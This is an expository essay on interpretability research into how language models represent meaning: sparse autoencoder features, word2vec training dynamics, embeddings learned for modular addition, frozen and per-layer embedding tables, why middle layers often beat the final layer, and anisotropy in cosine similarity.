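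If hidden states split neatly into such parts, the vector for "king" might be the sum of masculine, royal and leader. The word's meaning would then come from these parts rather than from its place among other words. The layers would refine a vector by adding and removing parts. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", they might remove ferocious from the vector for "lion" and add cuddly.

Grindrod replies that being able to rebuild a vector from parts doesn't make those parts components of its meaning. One could print every English word on its own sheet, cut each sheet into ten columns and reassemble the words from a stock of columns, but no column would be a component of a meaning. The features that autoencoders find also seem unsuited to being components of meaning. For "growing" in the fourth sentence of *Moby-Dick*, an autoencoder for a one-layer model found four main features. The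 strongest responds to "grow" and its other forms, so it is nearly the word itself. The others respond to the ending "-ing", to words that go with "I" and "me", and to verbs about the body.

Adding features can make the problem worse. A small autoencoder might learn features for circle, square, red, blue and green. A larger one might instead learn all six combinations of colour and shape, because it can then represent a blue square with one feature instead of two. Another might replace a feature for women's names with one for women's names other than "Lily". Templeton and colleagues used up to 34 million features, far more than there are words. An autoencoder with that many can represent its inputs without finding a small set of basic meanings.

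Grindrod concludes that features belong in the same network as words and stand in the same relations of similarity, so holism still holds. This conclusion requires features to be countable. Between any two directions there is a third, so if every direction were a feature, the features could not form a network of separate points. To argue that not every direction is a feature, Grindrod appeals to the intuition that nothing meaningful should lie halfway between a feature for salt and one for air conditioning.

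The case against composition is strongest for current autoencoders. It relies on one hand-picked word and small samples of mostly machine-written labels, and newer designs that encourage general features reduce the splitting. It also barely weakens Hinton's account, which already combined a word's features with its relations to other words.

### Replies, and what evidence could settle

Those who think interacting features are enough for understanding can answer the octopus argument by denying that text is mere form. People write about the world, and their sentences keep some of its order. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that the verbs in "Veni, vidi, vici" follow the order of the events. Features that track whatever produced such patterns help a model predict text well. Piantadosi and Hill went further in 2022 and argued that a concept's meaning lies mainly in its role among other concepts.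 On that view, a model whose features interact in the right way already has the meaning and needs no further link to the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow, but not for words like "dog". A sceptic can also reject the comparison with uranium, because people who have never seen it have seen metals and rocks, and can connect the new word to those. A text-only model has no such starting point. The objection is weaker against recent robot models, which learn from images, the robot's own movements and the results of its actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully.

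Several of these disputes are empirical. Researchers can test a network on new problems and disable parts of it to distinguish a general method from memorized answers. They can train autoencoders of different sizes on the same hidden states and check whether any features stay the same across sizes. They could also train a model on ratings from judges who share a known false belief and check whether its internal states match that belief or the facts.

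Other disputes would remain even after all the measurements were done. If understanding requires consciousness or the recovery of a speaker's intent, no evidence of features and compact mechanisms is enough. A pocket calculator also follows a compact rule for addition, and few people would say it understands. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the network learned its rule from examples, whereas engineers built the calculator's rule in. Two people who know exactly how both devices work can still disagree about whether that difference amounts to understanding.

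## What training changes, and how much meaning the initial vectors must hold

In word2vec, learning consists entirely of refining the initial embeddings, but a deep model also learns the weights of its layers. To find out how much of the learning happens in the embeddings and how much in the layers, researchers have frozen one and trained the other.

### Word2vec, where the vectors are all there is

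Word2vec keeps two vectors for each word: v for when the word is at the centre of a stretch of text, and u for when it is a neighbour of the central word. In its usual version, skip-gram with negative sampling, each training step takes a central word, one of its real neighbours and a few words drawn at random. The loss is

loss = −ln σ(v·u) − Σ ln σ(−v·n)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and the sum covers the vectors n of the random words. The value σ(v·u) is the estimated probability that the pair really occurred together. Training therefore raises the dot product with real neighbours and lowers it with random words.

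Suppose v = (0.1, 0) and a real neighbour has u = (0, 0.2). Their dot product is 0, so σ is 0.5. With a step size of 1 and u held fixed, the update is

v_new = v + (1 − σ(v·u)) u = (0.1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0.2) = (0.1, 0.1)

and the dot product rises from 0 to 0.02. If the next random word has the vector (0.2, 0), the update subtracts about half of it and leaves v at roughly (0, 0.1). In practice, word2vec adjusts the neighbour's vector at the same time.

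Each positive update adds a multiple of the neighbour's vector to the word's own, so words with the same neighbours move in the same directions. "Coffee" and "tea" can end up close together even if they never appear in the same sentence.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out the order in which such a model learns. They replaced the loss with an approximation that holds for small vectors, gave each word a single vector for both roles, and weighted the word pairs so that very common words did not dominate. Training then makes the dot products between word vectors approximate a table of numbers:

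M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be if the words occurred independently. The entry is 0 for a pair that occurs together as often as chance predicts, 0.67 for a pair that occurs together twice as often as that, and −2 for a pair that never occurs together.

This table breaks down into separate patterns, its eigenvectors, each with a strength λ. A model that starts from tiny random vectors learns the patterns one at a time, strongest first. Each takes a time of about

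t = (1/λ) ln(λ/s₀)

where s₀ is the pattern's initial strength in the vectors. If s₀ is 0.001, a pattern of strength 10 takes 0.92 units of time and one of strength 5 takes 1.70. On Wikipedia, the first three patterns corresponded to biography, government and geography. By the hundredth, the words most closely associated with a pattern no longer had an obvious theme.

The original word2vec learned similar patterns, though the periods in which it learned them overlapped somewhat. It solved 68% of a standard set of analogies, and the simplified version solved 65%. An analogy such as "man is to woman as king is to queen" works if the difference between the first two vectors is about the same as the difference between the last two. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025) note that this structure already appears in the strongest patterns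 of a closely related table.

Further training does not always make these differences cleaner. Karkada and colleagues found that a few patterns carry most of the information about a relation such as "went" to "going", and that patterns learned later can add more noise than signal. "Refinement" is slightly misleading even for word2vec, because its vectors start out random and have no meaning to refine.

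### Numbers on a circle

In a transformer, the correction to an embedding passes back through every layer, so it depends on what the layers do with the vector. A network small enough to analyze in detail shows how the embeddings and the layers adapt to each other. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Beckmann and Queloz use this network as an example of a compact mechanism. Its input has the form "a b =", and its embedding table gives each number a vector with 128 components. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

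At first, the vector for 5 is random and has no particular relation to the vector for 6. After training, the table consists almost entirely of sines and cosines at six frequencies, five of which the rest of the network uses. For each of these frequencies, k, the vector for the number a includes the point

(cos(2πka/113), sin(2πka/113))

which lies on a circle. At k = 14, going from one number to the next means turning by about 45 degrees. Eight such steps come almost full circle, so 5 lies right beside 13 and well away from 6. The vectors therefore don't arrange the numbers by size, which would be of little use in this task.

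The circle helps because adding numbers becomes adding angles, and angles automatically wrap around at 360 degrees. On a 12-hour clock, 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. Their sum is 420 degrees, the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, and 5 + 9 is 2 modulo 12.

But the network holds coordinates, not angles. The points for 5 and 9 are (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1), and simply adding them gives (−0.87, −0.5). That is the position of 7, halfway between the two numbers. To get their sum, the network has to multiply coordinates:

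cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

With x at 150 degrees and y at 270, these give 0.5 and 0.87, which is the position of 2.

The attention and feed-forward steps do this multiplication. Attention can produce products because it multiplies values by weights, and both depend on the input. Two of the four heads computed these products, while the other two mainly enlarged the embeddings. Of the 512 feed-forward neurons, 433 closely matched a combination of such products at a single frequency. The unembedding then uses the resulting angles to score each possible answer with a sum of cosines.

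Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network depends on these frequencies. Removing any one of the five from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

The embedding table's concentration on a few frequencies increased most sharply after about 9,400 passes through the training data, when the network had already learned its general method and was losing its memorized answers. So the layers learned to use the embeddings before the tidy circles had fully formed.

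Other networks divide the work differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites research in which changing the training settings led to a different mechanism for the same task. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), the researchers left the inner layers at their random starting weights and trained only the embeddings and the unembedding. The models consistently reached perfect accuracy on four algorithmic tasks, though this generally required training both tables.

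This is the best support for the claim outside word2vec. A random layer computes many arbitrary combinations of its inputs, and training can find embeddings that make some of those combinations useful. But the tasks were small, and the unembedding was trained too.

### Models whose initial vectors never change

The opposite experiment freezes the embedding table and trains everything else. In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) made the frozen vectors from pictures of the tokens' characters. A program drew each token in a standard font, resized the drawing to a 32-by-32 grid, and turned the pixels into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Principal component analysis then re-expressed these vectors along the directions in which they varied most. The models had up to 0.5 billion parameters and trained on about 9 billion tokens. In the main comparison, the training loss fell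 along nearly the same curve as for an otherwise identical model with a learned table.

Bochkov also reported that the frozen model scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with 22.3% against 11.4%. He proposed that learned embeddings suffer from "representational interference" because they have to encode both a token's form and its meaning. The scores don't support this explanation, because both are below the 25% expected from guessing among MMLU's four options. A score of 11% is more likely to reflect a problem with the answer format or the scoring than a lack of knowledge.

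Pictures of characters also carry some meaning, since words like "walk" and "walks" look alike and are related in meaning. As a control, Bochkov replaced the pictures with random black and white pixels. The model still learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly. The information in spelling may explain some of that difference, but the two kinds of image could also differ in other ways that affect training.

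His later experiments removed the pictures. In *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (Bochkov, 2026), he gave each of 65,536 tokens only its own number in binary, 16 zeros and ones, which the model repeated 64 times to fill its input vector. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, averaged 2.36 with these codes, 2.39 with a scrambled version, and 2.44 with a learned table, over three training runs each. Runs of the same design differed by more than 4%, so these results don't establish that any of the three is better.

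A larger test did find a drawback to the fixed codes. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, Bochkov (2026) trained five models with about 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. One had a learned table, and the other four had variants of the fixed codes.

| Test | Learned table | Fixed codes | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choose the best continuation) | 57.8% | 51.4–53.3% | 25% |
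| PIQA (physical common sense) | 72.7% | 70.5–71.5% | 50% |
| LAMBADA (supply the last word of a passage) | 47.7% | 42.3–44.5% | Almost 0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25.3% | 24.7–26.1% | 25% |

The MMLU scores are uninformative because no model did noticeably better than guessing. On the other three tests, the fixed-code models clearly learned a good deal about language, but less than the model with a learned table. Before the halfway point of training, that model had reached 54.2% on HellaSwag, higher than the final score of any other model. On LAMBADA, its lead over the best fixed-code model grew from 1.5 points near the halfway point to 3.2 at the end, so the fixed-code models weren't catching up. But Bochkov trained only one model of each kind, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

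The difference in parameter count doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. A learned table of this kind contains about 100 million parameters. One of the fixed-code models had an extra layer with two thirds as many, and it still scored only 52.9% on HellaSwag.

The codes may be part of the handicap. Tokens 1, 4 and 5 have codes ending in 001, 100 and 101, so before any nonlinear step, a layer must treat token 5 as the sum of tokens 1 and 4, whatever the three tokens mean. The network has to undo this. Vector length matters too. A token with eight ones in its code entered the residual stream as a vector of length 32. Rescaling the codes to a length of about 0.9, where learned embeddings start, raised the LAMBADA score from 42.8% to 44.5% without adding any information about meaning.

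Bochkov lists experiments that would separate these causes, such as using a learned table with only 16 numbers per token, or replacing the binary codes with fixed random vectors. He also points out that the unembedding, at the model's output, still had a full learned vector for every token in the vocabulary, so only the input lacked learned token vectors.

The frozen models show that a model can learn a fair amount of language even when its initial vectors only distinguish one token from another. Ordinary embeddings may still hold meaning, however. When Bochkov plotted the learned embedding table of an existing model, Mistral Nemo, words for numbers, professions and animals tended to lie near others of their kind.

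### Lookup vectors in deeper layers and for whole phrases

Even if the layers can build meaning from bare token codes, some recent designs add embedding tables rather than shrink the original one. Gemma 3n, a family of Google models for phones and laptops, has per-layer embeddings, which give each layer its own vector for the current token. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n* presents them as a way to save memory. The two models have 5 and 8 billion parameters but need about as much memory as ordinary models with 2 and 4 billion.

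Raschka's *per layer embeddings* explains how the method works in the later Gemma 4. The token's number selects one vector for each layer, and the model adds a transformed copy of the ordinary embedding to each. Inside the layer, the hidden state gates this vector, controlling how much of it gets through, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream. "Bank" thus retrieves the same vectors in every sentence, but the model can use them differently after "river" and after "savings".

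With a single embedding table, any information specific to "bank" that layer 20 uses has to stay in the residual stream through the first 19 layers, or those layers have to recompute it. Per-layer tables can supply it directly to layer 20. That would explain why the design might help, but as Raschka notes, outsiders have to rely on Google's claim that it is worthwhile.

DeepSeek's Engram has better published evidence. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, gave a 30-layer model stored vectors for sequences of two and three tokens. There are far too many possible sequences for each to have its own row, so hash functions assign them to rows that several sequences may share. The model looks up the sequences that end at the current position, turns the retrieved numbers into a key k and a value v, and adds the value to the hidden state:

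h_new = h + αv, with α = σ(Norm(h)·Norm(k) / √d)

Here d is the length of the hidden state, and the formula omits a small convolution. The gate α is close to 0 when the stored vector doesn't fit the context. This protects the model when two phrases share a row or one phrase has several meanings.

Both models had 26.7 billion parameters and used 3.8 billion per token, but one had 5.7 billion parameters of phrase vectors in place of some of its experts. That model did better on MMLU (60.4% against 57.4%), and its gain was larger on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (55.9% against 50.9%), although one might have expected a phrase table to help mainly with facts.

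Cheng and colleagues attribute this to early layers having less work to do. They cite an earlier study of how a model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the word "Wales", the model represents a country in the first layers, a royal title in the next ones, and Diana only at the sixth. Early layers similarly reassemble words that the tokenizer has split. A lookup can supply "Princess of Wales" in one step, but attention still has to bring in "Diana", which lies outside the lookup's three-token window.

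Two measurements support this explanation. The logit lens showed predictions approaching their final form in earlier layers of the model with Engram, and that model's hidden states after layer 5 were most similar to those of the model without Engram after about layer 12. But Cheng and colleagues made the second comparison at the last token of names, where a phrase table should help most, so the model probably doesn't gain seven layers' worth of processing on every token.

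In a smaller, 12-layer model, a single phrase table worked best at layer 2. At layer 1, attention has not yet brought in any context for the gate to use, and by the deeper layers, the network has already done part of the work that the table would save.

When the researchers switched off the phrase vectors in the finished large model, it kept only 29% of its score on a trivia test but 93% on one test of reading comprehension. The model had learned to rely on its table of vectors for trivia, but ordinary layers can store most of these facts too. The model without Engram scored 48.8% on the same trivia test, against 50.7% for the model with it.

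### How much of the claim survives

The claim fails as a general account of how deep language models learn. A model whose initial vectors never change can still learn to predict text, so most of what it learns must be in its other weights. In the largest model Bochkov trained with a learned table, the table held under 6% of the parameters. Training mainly improves how the model turns initial vectors into contextual ones during the forward pass, which is the other sense of refinement.

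Training does normally put some meaning into the embedding table, and the model performs better as a result. The size of this benefit is hard to judge from the frozen models, because their binary codes may be an especially difficult starting point. A more direct test would be to copy the table from a trained model, freeze it, and train new layers on top. The reduction in training needed to reach a given loss would measure how much of the learning the table had captured.

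Engram also suggests that the embedding table is limited partly by what it has entries for. Much of what is fixed about language belongs to phrases and names, such as "Princess of Wales", which have no row in a table of single tokens. With larger tables, stored vectors can replace more of the network's computation, but only up to a point. When Cheng and colleagues varied how spare parameters were split between phrase vectors and experts, the loss was lowest with about 20 to 25% in the phrase table and rose again as the table's share grew.

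## Whether the final layer or a middle layer gives the best representation

In most tests on language models, a middle layer represents a text better than the last layer does, though one might expect the last layer to do best if a deep model builds most of its meaning in its layers. The interpretation of this result depends on what it means for one layer to represent "more" than another. In one sense, no layer can improve on the initial embeddings.

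### Information and how easy it is to extract

Each layer computes its output from the hidden states it receives and has no other source of information about the text. Over all positions together, its output therefore can't contain more information about the text than its input did:

I(text; H_next) ≤ I(text; H)

H stands for all the hidden states entering the layer, and H_next for all those leaving it. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The initial embeddings and their order already identify every token, so by this measure they are as good as any later layer.

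A single position can still gain information, as "bank" does when attention brings in the river. Information can also become easier to extract. Suppose a vector's first component is −1 if a review contains "not" and 1 otherwise, and its second is 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". A feed-forward network with two neurons can compute max(0, x + y) + max(0, −x − y) from these components and add the result to the vector as a third:

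| Review | First two components | Third component |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | (1, 1) | 2 |
| "not bad" | (−1, −1) | 2 |
| "bad" | (1, −1) | 0 |
| "not good" | (−1, 1) | 0 |

A linear probe on the first two components can classify at most three of the four reviews correctly, because no straight line separates the praise from the criticism. With the third component added, it can classify all four, although the vector contains no new information. Later layers can also make a property harder to extract. Researchers looking for the best layer usually want the one from which a simple classifier gets the most right answers.

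### Whether the final vector still identifies the text

When a model goes from the Eiffel Tower to "France" to "Paris", its final vector still keeps everything in a strict sense, even though "France" may seem to be lost. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, with probability one, a transformer that predicts the next token is injective, meaning that it gives any two different texts different final vectors at their last position.

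For two texts s and s′ and a model with weights θ, the proof considers

g(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

where r is the final representation at the last position. The two texts collide if g is zero. If every part of the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, then so is g. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that separate any two texts, so g is not zero everywhere, and randomly drawn weights have no chance of producing a collision. They also show that a step of gradient descent almost never squeezes a region of weights that has volume into one that has none, so training doesn't create collisions either.

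The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum text length, starting weights from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of training steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. It also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Different texts can still get the same representation by design, for instance if two tokens have identical rows in the embedding table. The one-layer "bank" model also gives the same result for "old river" and "river old". *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that components such as normalization map different vectors to the same output, so a model is invertible only for a restricted set of inputs, not for arbitrary vectors.

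Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of texts in each of several models and found no collisions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest vectors were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a text from one layer's hidden states by trying tokens at each position in turn. It reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 without error. But the algorithm needs the hidden states at every position, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work.

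So when Feucht and colleagues' probes could no longer identify a word's separate tokens, the information about those tokens was almost certainly still there, but hard to extract. But injectivity can't be what makes a representation good, because the theorem also applies to an untrained model with random weights.

### Middle layers in tests of text embeddings

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared layers by how useful their vectors are for 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which involve classifying texts, grouping them or ranking them by relevance. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are next-token transformers, the bidirectional BERT, and Mamba, which processes text with a recurrent mechanism instead of attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average advantage ranged from 2% to 16%, and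 the best layer was often near the middle.

They explain this as a balance. Early layers still contain a lot of low-level noise, such as the exact form of each word, while the last layer specializes in the training task. In between, the model has discarded much of the noise but kept most of what matters. To measure how far a layer compresses a text, they put the hidden states of its tokens into the rows of a matrix Z and compute the eigenvalues λ of ZZᵀ, the table of dot products between all pairs of rows. The matrix-based entropy is

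S_α = 1/(1 − α) · ln Σ pᵢ^α, with pᵢ = λᵢ / Σ λⱼ

They mostly use the limit as α approaches 1, which is

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy is low when the vectors lie mostly along a few directions. For the initial vectors of "river" and "savings", (0, 2) and (2, 0), both eigenvalues are 4, so each has a share of 0.5. The entropy is 0.69, the highest possible for two vectors. For the two contextual vectors of "bank", (1.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 1.5), the eigenvalues are 16 and 1, so their shares are 0.94 and 0.06. The entropy drops to 0.22 because the vectors point in similar directions.

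In Pythia, this entropy fell sharply in the middle layers. The dip was deeper in larger models and grew during training. Skean and colleagues took it as a sign that the middle layers filter out unneeded information.

Their own comparison gives a reason for doubt, because middle layers can do well without a deep dip in entropy. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout and Mamba's changed little, yet both models had intermediate layers that beat the last one. Within Pythia, entropy also followed task scores less closely than other measures, such as how little a text's vector changed when the researchers altered a few characters.

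A later study, which shares two authors with this one, traces the dip to a single token. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that the vector of the marker at the start of the text becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others in the middle layers. If M is its squared length and R is the total squared length of all the other vectors, the largest eigenvalue has a share of at least

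M / (M + R)

If a marker is 1,000 times as long as each of 99 other vectors, that share is more than 0.9999, and the entropy is close to zero even if the other 99 point in completely different directions. When the researchers removed the feed-forward output that creates the long vector in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

So the dip is poor evidence that the model has compressed the content of the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still think the long vector has a purpose. Many attention heads put most of their weight on the marker, whose value vector is close to zero, so these heads add almost nothing. The researchers think this stops the model from mixing the tokens too much. They divide the network into three phases (mixing, compression and refinement), where Lad and colleagues have four stages. The boundaries between the three phases are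 at about 20% and 85% of the depth. Performance on embedding tasks peaks in the middle phase, while text generation benefits from all the layers.

### Where inside a layer to read

A layer contains several intermediate results, but most studies use only its output. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes at eight points inside each layer, including the normalized copies that enter attention and the feed-forward network. They ran more than 144,000 evaluations. About 54,000 of these were on nine language models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with the probes classifying texts from 24 tasks in 31 languages.

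The best place to read was almost always the normalized copy that enters the feed-forward network, somewhere between 50% and 70% of the way through the model. A selection of the accuracies shows how much the point inside the layer matters:

| Model | Final layer's output | Layer output at 60% depth | Normalized copy at 60% depth | Best point found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6% | 55.5% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
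| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | 61.3% | 62.3% | 62.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.6% | 58.3% | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | 62.6% | 64.2% | 64.3% |

On average, the normalized copy at 60% depth recovered 86% of the possible gain over the final layer. Using the output of the best layer for each model recovered just 39%. The 86% is probably a little high for other models, because Odonnat and colleagues chose this point after seeing the results on the same tasks.

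The model computes the normalized copy directly from the residual stream, so the copy contains no extra information and is only easier to use. One plausible reason is that the researchers averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a text. Normalization gives these vectors similar lengths, which prevents a few long ones from dominating the average. The researchers left special tokens out of the averages, so the start-of-text marker can't fully explain the middle layers' advantage. Even without normalization, the output at 60% depth beat the final output in eight of the nine models.

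The other 90,000 or so evaluations covered 15 image models and 18 sets of pictures. In these, the best point was most often inside the last layer's feed-forward network, just after the nonlinear function. The vector at that point is usually longer than the residual stream, which gives a probe more numbers to work with. Length alone doesn't explain the result, because the vector just before the nonlinear function is equally long but was the best choice in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with 65% for the one after it.

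The best layer also depended on how familiar the images were to the model. When Odonnat and colleagues blurred the test images or added noise, the best results came from earlier layers. When they fine-tuned a model on the task, accuracy rose steadily up to the last layers.

### Models trained to produce embeddings

That fine-tuning result helps explain why embedding models are an exception. Their training typically compares the output vectors of whole texts and moves those of related texts closer together. The information needed to judge similarity therefore has to be easy to extract at the output, which next-token training doesn't require.

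An ordinary model may already have much of this information in its middle layers. Representations taken from 60% of the way through Gemma 3 4B, with no further training, matched those of GritLM-7B, a larger model trained to produce embeddings. But Gemma 3 12B did no better than EmbeddingGemma, a small embedding model derived from the same family, so a small model can still do well when it is trained for the purpose.

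### Combining layers

A representation can combine several layers. ELMo averaged its layers, and newer methods combine them in other ways. In *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) select three or four layers and join their vectors end to end. Their method first picks the layer from which a linear regression best predicts the correct labels, with a bonus for vectors that spread evenly over many directions. It then removes from every other layer whatever the chosen one already accounts for, picks the layer that best explains the remaining errors, and repeats.

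On a task that sorts requests to a digital assistant by subject, they compared several ways to read ModernBERT, a 22-layer model trained to fill in hidden words:

| Layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 78.1% |
| Last four layers | 79.2% |
| Four layers at random | 93.9% |
| Four layers chosen by the method | 94.5% |

Including layers earlier than the last few made far more difference here than choosing exactly the right ones. The exact choice of layers may matter more in other models. In a speech model, the method picked the first four layers for detecting faked recordings and middle layers for recognizing emotions.

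Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher (2026), in *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry*, use every layer. They average each layer's vectors over the text and treat the results as nodes in a network. Each node exchanges learned messages with a few others, and the method pools all the nodes into one vector. On classification tasks, the pooled vector scored 25 percentage points higher on average than the best single layer and 33 points higher than the last layer.

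Much of that gain comes from the more powerful reader. On Banking77, which asks for the purpose of a bank customer's message, the results for Llama 3 8B were:

| What the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 68.3% |
| Best single layer | 71.9% |
| Last layer, through a small nonlinear network | 86.7% |
| All layers, through the message-passing network | 92.9% |

Combining layers scored 21 points higher than the best single layer, but a nonlinear network using only the last layer gained 15 of those points. Across four models and five classification tasks, this method beat the best single layer in 19 of 20 comparisons. In sentence-similarity tests, it lost to the best single layer in all 32 comparisons. The ranking of layers therefore depends on the task and the method used to read them.

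Results also depend on how well the model that reads the layers trains. A learned weighted average of the layers could have matched the best layer by putting all its weight there, yet it scored lower in all 20 classification comparisons. Ulanovski and colleagues also found that their network relied on all the layers about equally, and that labeling each vector with its layer usually made the network slightly worse. This fits the good results that Batra and colleagues got from random layers.

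### What the training objective explains

Skean and colleagues argue that middle layers give the best representations because models are trained to predict the next item in a sequence. In four image models they tested that aren't trained this way, accuracy kept rising to the last layer. In AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, accuracy peaked in the middle. But the last layer was also not the best in BERT and ModernBERT, which learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides.

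Odonnat and colleagues' results don't fit this argument well. Among image models with 307 million parameters, a supervised classifier gained 4.4 points on average from using the best layer and the best point within it, while AIMv2, AIM's successor, gained only 1.8. One difference is that AIMv2's image network passes its output to a separate decoder, which makes the predictions. A broader explanation that would cover both cases is that the last layer represents a text or picture less well for other purposes when its output has to serve a narrow task, such as next-token prediction. For example, a classifier deciding whether "river bank" is about nature could use an earlier vector in which the river is still prominent.

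Even for questions about the prediction itself, the last layer isn't always the best source. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how well a model's confidence in its answer to a multiple-choice question matches its chance of being right. They used the logit lens to find the probability each layer gives the model's final answer. The match was best at the last layer in English, but somewhat earlier in most other languages, from about layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3. They suggest that training mostly on English adapts the last layers to English at the expense of other languages.

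Comparisons with the brain also tend to favour middle layers. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-scan studies. Most fitted a linear map from a model's hidden states to a person's brain activity while both processed the same material. The map usually predicted brain activity best from intermediate layers, although in the encoder of the speech model Whisper it kept improving with depth. The studies differ so much in data and methods that López-Cardona and colleagues treat the advantage of intermediate layers as a qualitative pattern. Because the map is linear, it also measures how easily information can be extracted from a layer, much as a probe does.

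People who locate understanding in the final vector can reply that most of these tests measure something else. The tests on text typically average the vectors at every position, whereas the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position alone. The middle layers' advantage is evidence against their view if understanding means having information ready for many uses, but much weaker evidence if it means being able to continue a text correctly, since the model needs its last layers for that.

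The tasks are also simple. Sorting bank customers' messages by purpose requires features for subjects and intentions, which belong to the lowest of the three levels of understanding that Beckmann and Queloz distinguish. A high score at 60% depth is therefore weak evidence that that layer connects facts or applies a general method.

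## Whether closeness between vectors tracks closeness in meaning

A trained classifier can pick out the parts of a vector that matter for its task. Search engines and many research methods instead compare two vectors directly, usually by cosine similarity, and treat a high score as a sign that two words or texts have similar meanings. This works only if meaning accounts for most of the difference between the vectors. In language models, other factors often account for more of the difference than meaning does.

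### Vectors that crowd together

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vector changes from sentence to sentence in ELMo, BERT and the 12-layer version of GPT-2. The measure was the average cosine similarity between the word's vectors in different sentences, which would be 1 if context made no difference.

Raw scores of this kind are hard to interpret because of anisotropy, the crowding of vectors into a narrow range of directions. In GPT-2, random words had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. A summary on the Stanford AI Lab blog gives the example of a score of 0.95 for "dog". If vectors in that layer point in all directions, 0.95 means that context hardly changes the word. If any two words score above 0.95, the occurrences of "dog" have no more in common than random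 words do. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted a baseline for each layer:

adjusted self-similarity = average cos(same word) − average cos(random words)

By this measure, vectors became more specific to their context in the upper layers of all three models. The vectors for words like "the" and "of" varied the most across contexts, although these words don't have many distinct senses. Ethayarajh inferred that the models do not simply choose one of a few stored senses for each word. It also follows that two occurrences of a word can mean the same thing even if their vectors are far apart.

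The best-known result is that a single fixed vector could explain, on average, less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors. Ethayarajh calculated this share as σ₁² / Σ σᵢ², where the σᵢ are the singular values of a matrix of all the word's vectors, and again subtracted a baseline for random words. Before the subtraction, the share was about 30% in most layers of GPT-2.

The 30% is probably a share of the variation left after subtracting the word's average vector. It is too low to be a share of the vectors' total squared length. If vectors have equal lengths and an average cosine similarity of s, one direction must account for at least a share s of that total, and even random words in GPT-2 had an average similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8. If so, a word's occurrences differ from their average in many directions, but the average may still represent them fairly well.

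Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, provide some support for this. They trained classifiers to sort words into 34 classes. "Apple", for example, can be an organization or a food. The average of a word's vectors from one of BERT's upper layers predicted which classes the word can belong to better than any other fixed vector they tried. When they classified individual occurrences, the largest gains came in the lower layers, and the top two layers added little. BERT's top layers therefore make vectors more specific to a sentence without adding much information about what kind of thing a word refers to.

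### A few components that dominate the score

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of the crowding to between one and five components of the vector. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each component,

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖)

so they could calculate how much each component contributed. In GPT-2's next-to-last layer, three of the 768 components supplied about 81% of the average similarity between random tokens. In one layer of XLNet, another transformer from 2019, a single component supplied more than 99%.

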